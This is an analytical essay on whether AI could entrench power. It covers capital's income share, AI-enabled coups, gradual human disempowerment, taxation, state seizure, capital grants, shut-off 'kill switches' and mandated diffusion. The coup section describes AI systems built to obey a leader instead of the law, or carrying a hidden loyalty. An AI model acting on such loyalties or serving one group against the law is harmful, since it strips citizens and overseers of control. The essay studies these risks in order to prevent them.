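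Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts the extreme outcome in which workers' share of income falls to zero. For that to happen, machines would have to either replace people perfectly in every task or keep earning enough to attract new savings forever, however many machines there already were. A shortage of land could prevent the second, and so could obsolescence, because investors also have to recover the value their machines lose when better ones appear. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30 percent of their value each year. At that rate, chips would be worth about a sixth of their original price after five years.

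This objection is weaker against the claim about entrenchment. Albrecht accepts that the owners of capital could end up with 60 or 70 percent of income while workers still earned wages. He also measures inequality by capital's share of income, which does not show how few people own the capital.

A weaker point in the claim is its assumption that governments will keep protecting large fortunes. The blogger Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that key assumptions in these debates, including this one, often go unstated. A group whose share doubles every 38 years would need that protection to last through nine or ten American presidential elections for each doubling.

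### Fewer people to persuade

People who want to rule a country need the cooperation of others, however rich they are. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the parliament avoided using force, and its members voted to end martial law within three hours. Large projects also need many people, any of whom can object, tell a journalist or quit. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million.

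*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. The danger would build up in steps:

1. Governments give AI systems more of the work of soldiers, police and officials, perhaps because a foreign rival is doing the same.
2. Fewer people then have to agree before an order takes effect.
3. A head of government, a general or a company executive gets enough of these systems to obey them instead of the law.
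4. People who would have refused to take part no longer have a part to refuse.

Such a coup would be easier if developers built military AI to obey a particular leader, if somebody hid a loyalty in a system that everyone else trusted, or if a few people had exclusive use of AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Access to an ordinary chatbot would not change who controls an army's drones. But broader access could help prevent one group from having exclusive use of the most powerful systems, and Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers share these systems with several independent bodies. A parliament might then get AI advice as good as the president's. They also want military AI to follow the law even when a leader orders otherwise.

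Nobody has carried out a coup this way, so the concern is based on reasoning and the history of ordinary coups. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, that militaries will probably be cautious about autonomous weapons, and that seizing one government would still be a long way from controlling the world. The first two points suggest that a coup is less likely in the next few years. They are weaker evidence about a period when machines do most of an army's work, because no mature democracy has yet had such an army.

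A ruler who took power with machines might also be unusually hard to remove. Insiders overthrew about two-thirds of the dictators in Milan Svolik's count, and a ruler who needed few human insiders would have fewer people to fear. But the ruler would depend heavily on the machines and on whoever maintained them.

Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could keep some bargaining power even if nobody needed their work. People can have power because their work is needed or because they can cause destruction, and AI may make destruction easier. They hope for a milder version of this power, strong enough to give people a say without endangering the world. A reader who helped write a paper on gradual disempowerment replied beneath the essay that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A government would also have a reason to watch or confine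 anyone who might use such weapons. The reply is convincing, and a democracy that depended on the threat of mass murder would be worth little to its citizens.

### Slow loss of influence

People could lose influence without a coup, and without anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with two ways people keep an economy or a government working for them. They deliberately vote, strike and boycott companies. They also have influence without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending about 70 percent.

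AI could weaken people's economic and political influence at the same time. A firm that makes people check every decision falls behind a competitor that lets AI decide, so managers hand over more decisions. Students who expect AI to do accounting stop training as accountants, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to use AI. Firms that profit from the change can lobby against limits on it, so voters who want to protect jobs must work through a political system that those firms influence.

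Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome and a severe one. In the mild one, people live well on dividends or government payments but have little effect on what the economy produces. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Broad access to AI prevents neither outcome and may even bring them about faster, since every firm can then replace its staff.

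Even the owners could lose their influence. A shareholder who keeps overruling an AI manager may earn less than one who doesn't, so over time more of the remaining owners would be people who let the AI decide. They would still have the legal right to the income, but an AI too fast and complex for them to supervise would make the decisions.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. Their expectations can matter more than the facts, as when customers wrongly believe that a bank is failing and make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause a political upheaval before the AI exists, which Jedlička calls a social singularity.

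The AI employees' letter about slowing development and the subscribers' lawsuit against a slowdown, both from 2026, are small signs of such a reaction. Jedlička is probably right that people won't lose influence smoothly and without resistance. But the objectors may still lose, and their chances are best while firms and armies still need them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

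### Can people afford to wait?

Other developers have matched the best AI models within months. Optimists about diffusion therefore argue that people who lack a new ability can wait for a cheaper copy, and that the owner's advantage expires before it becomes entrenched. 80,000 Hours accepts that an intelligence explosion might not happen, or might end soon enough for other developers to catch up. But if the leader started far enough ahead, it might make its advantage last.

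The disagreement depends on whether an owner could gain a lasting advantage during its exclusive period. America's atomic monopoly supports the optimists' view. It lasted four years, and the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. This was partly because the country had only nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and partly because few Americans wanted a new war.

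The conquest of Sudan supports the pessimists, because a lead in weapons gave Britain control over territory and law that lasted much longer than the lead itself. At the battle of Omdurman in 1898, an army under British command used machine guns and modern artillery to kill more than 10,000 Sudanese soldiers, and lost about 50 of its own. The weapons soon spread to many other armies, but Britain dominated Sudan until 1956, and ruling the country let it control who there could own a modern gun. The colonial powers had already signed a treaty in 1890 restricting the sale of such guns across most of Africa.

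AI might let an owner do more before outsiders catch up. If AI makes the work in a three-year plan ten times faster, the plan takes less than four months, about as long as the best open-weight models lagged behind the frontier in early 2026. Software work and negotiations might speed up that much, but building a factory and connecting it to the electricity grid would not. An owner that could entrench itself by hacking or persuasion would therefore need a much shorter lead than one that had to build an army of robots.

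Even a small chance of permanent exclusion from a technology can matter more than a certain delay. A 3 percent chance of going without it for a century means losing three years of its benefits on average, the same as a certain three-year wait. People who expect a wait of a few years and people who fear a lasting monopoly may therefore have more similar forecasts than it seems.

The restrictions of 2026 mostly delayed the paying public's access by weeks and gave defenders time to fix software flaws. These delays were probably too short to entrench anybody. A model that a developer never announces is more worrying, because outsiders wouldn't know that a period of exclusive access had begun.

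### Rivals

No company has led AI for long. Google researchers invented the Transformer in 2017, but OpenAI used it to build the first chatbot with a mass audience. OpenAI's GPT-4 then led most comparisons for about a year. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business use of language models fell from 50 percent in late 2023 to 25 percent in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 32 percent. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic reported more revenue than OpenAI.

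This is good evidence that an early lead doesn't automatically protect a company. It is weaker evidence about a company whose AI could do the research, since none of these leaders had such a system. The same investors can also profit from several competitors. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 and sells its own AI products, while Google owns part of Anthropic. When one laboratory overtakes another, power may pass to different managers while much of the wealth stays with the same investors.

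Breaking up a company can have a similar result. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to split into 34 companies. John D. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the original and received the same share of each new one. The order limited what any one company could do to its customers, but as the companies rose in value, Rockefeller had even more money to spend on influence.

### Taxes

A fairly small tax could stop wealth from concentrating in the example above. If the owners' wealth grows by 12 percent a year and total wealth by 10 percent, an annual tax of about 1.8 percent on the owners' wealth keeps their share constant, since 1.12 × 0.982 is roughly 1.10. This assumes that the tax doesn't slow the rest of the economy and that the owners can't avoid it.

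Avoidance is the main difficulty with taxing wealth. Twelve OECD countries taxed people's net wealth in 1990, but only four did in 2017, partly because rich people could move their money abroad. Trammell and Patel expect automation to make this easier, because a robot factory doesn't need to be near skilled workers. Automation would also let capital move faster by raising returns. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much as the other after about a decade if returns are 5 percent a year, or in less than a year if they are 100 percent.

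Countries can cooperate against tax havens. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on certain payments if they hid American customers' accounts, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. But Switzerland was small and needed access to American markets. Trammell and Patel point out that a haven full of self-replicating machines might soon have a larger economy than the countries trying to punish it.

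The timing of a tax matters as well. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat taxing fully autonomous AI as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch. A high tax now pays for more benefits but slows the growth in machines, leaving fewer to tax later, so the best rate depends on how much people care about the future. Albrecht warns that taxing capital hurts workers as long as production needs them, because investors buy fewer machines and each worker then produces and earns less. His warning applies more to the next decade or two than to a world in which nobody needs workers, but a government would have to set up the tax before that world arrived.

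Some governments have taxed fortunes very heavily. After the Second World War, Japan imposed a one-off tax on property, with a top rate of 90 percent, while under American occupation. Defeat had already broken the power of many owners.

### When the state overrules the owners

A government that controls its own police can usually defeat a company. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and then one of China's richest people, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, officials stopped the record stock offering of Ant Group, a payments company he controlled. By early 2023 he had agreed to give up control of Ant. AI companies are similarly exposed to government pressure because their data centres can't be hidden and need land, permits and enormous amounts of electricity.

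Courts can protect owners from government seizure. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize the mills, and the companies got them back. The result might have been different if Congress had passed a law authorizing the seizure. Owners in a democracy are therefore safer from a president acting alone than from a majority of legislators, though they can lobby the legislators.

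Taking a company's assets from a powerful owner doesn't necessarily spread power. Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, in 2003, and the next year the government auctioned the main oilfields of his company Yukos for unpaid taxes. The oilfields ended up with the state oil company Rosneft, whose chairman was a senior aide to President Putin, so power moved from Khodorkovsky to the president's circle. If a government took over the leading AI laboratories, whether power spread would similarly depend on who could overrule the person in charge. *AI-Enabled Coups* treats heads of government as a danger alongside company executives for this reason.

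Trammell and Patel mention a milder version of state ownership, in which the government could own all the machines, let AI managers compete with one another, and share the income equally. That would solve the problem of unequal wealth. But citizens would have to trust their politicians with everything, and opposition parties would have no private source of money.

### Three ways to spread control

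Other proposals are meant to spread power more widely than private or government control would. Two come from Trammell and Ho's survey of redistribution schemes. A third comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who argues in his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power* that governments should force technology to spread.

| Proposal | What people would get | What they would still depend on | If an owner ignored the courts |
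|---|---|---|---|
| Capital grants | Dividends and votes | Managers, and other shareholders | They could lose both |
| Shut-off rights | The power to stop some machines | The owner, for income and use | Their switches would work until the owner removed them |
| Mandated diffusion | Designs and knowledge | Whoever owns the chips and factories | They would keep what they had already learned |

With capital grants, the state gives each citizen shares in companies, perhaps with limits on selling them. Trammell and Ho think this offers more control than a basic income. A government can lose its power to tax a company that moves abroad, but the shareholders keep their dividends and votes.

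Russia shows why the limits on selling might matter. In 1992 its government began giving almost every citizen vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and managers and wealthy investors gained control of much of the country's industry.

Even shares that cannot be sold can become less important over time. Suppose citizens receive 30 percent of all capital and live on the dividends, while the other owners reinvest and their holdings grow by 10 percent a year. After 20 years the citizens' share has fallen to about 6 percent. They are no poorer, but the other owners can outvote them on everything. Preventing this would require repeated grants or a continuing tax on the largest owners, and therefore a government still willing to act against them. A company could also give its founders special voting shares, as Anthropic has, which would leave citizens with income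 but little control from the beginning.

Shut-off rights would let citizens do something like go on strike. Each citizen would own a piece of equipment, such as a rack of chips, fitted with a device that could redirect it, switch it off or destroy it. Trammell and Ho offer this "kill switch" partly to show what the strongest possible control would look like, and they acknowledge that a badly designed one would carry immense risks. A hacker who gained control of all the switches could turn off hospitals and power stations. Making each piece small would limit the harm one person could do. If a million people each controlled a millionth of a data centre, 300,000 of them acting together could still stop 30% of it.

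The rights would be much harder to extend to machines that citizens were never given. An owner could build new data centres without switches, perhaps in another country. If the total number of machines doubled every year and all the new ones lacked switches, citizens would control only about 3 percent of them after five years. To keep their leverage, citizens would need inspectors to find the machines without switches and a government prepared to shut those machines down.

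Buterin would spread the technology itself. He thinks slowness and poor coordination used to limit large organisations, as did the loss of knowledge when employees left and competitors imitated their products. He argues that automation reduces the first limit, and software that stays on a company's own computers reduces the second. He wants governments to compensate by requiring companies to let their technology spread. The European Union took a small step in this direction when it required phone makers to use a common charging socket, and some places refuse to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

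He also suggests that governments could go further and tax products according to how much of their technology the maker keeps proprietary, with no tax if the maker publishes it. They could also protect people who build products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission, such as a different app for reading the same social network. Users could then stop using the company's app and still keep in touch with their friends on the network.

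A tax on secrecy would make some inventions less profitable, so firms might develop fewer of them. This loss seems tolerable if the tax is moderate. The risk of spreading something dangerous is harder to accept, because a government can't recall a published weapon design, or an AI model that helps people make weapons, the way it can cancel a bad tax. Buterin proposes developing defences at the same time, such as better computer security and protection against disease, so that a world with many powerful groups would be safer. That would help if the defences arrived first. A mandate could exempt dangerous abilities in the meantime, but somebody would have to decide which ones, and owners would have a strong incentive to lobby that person.
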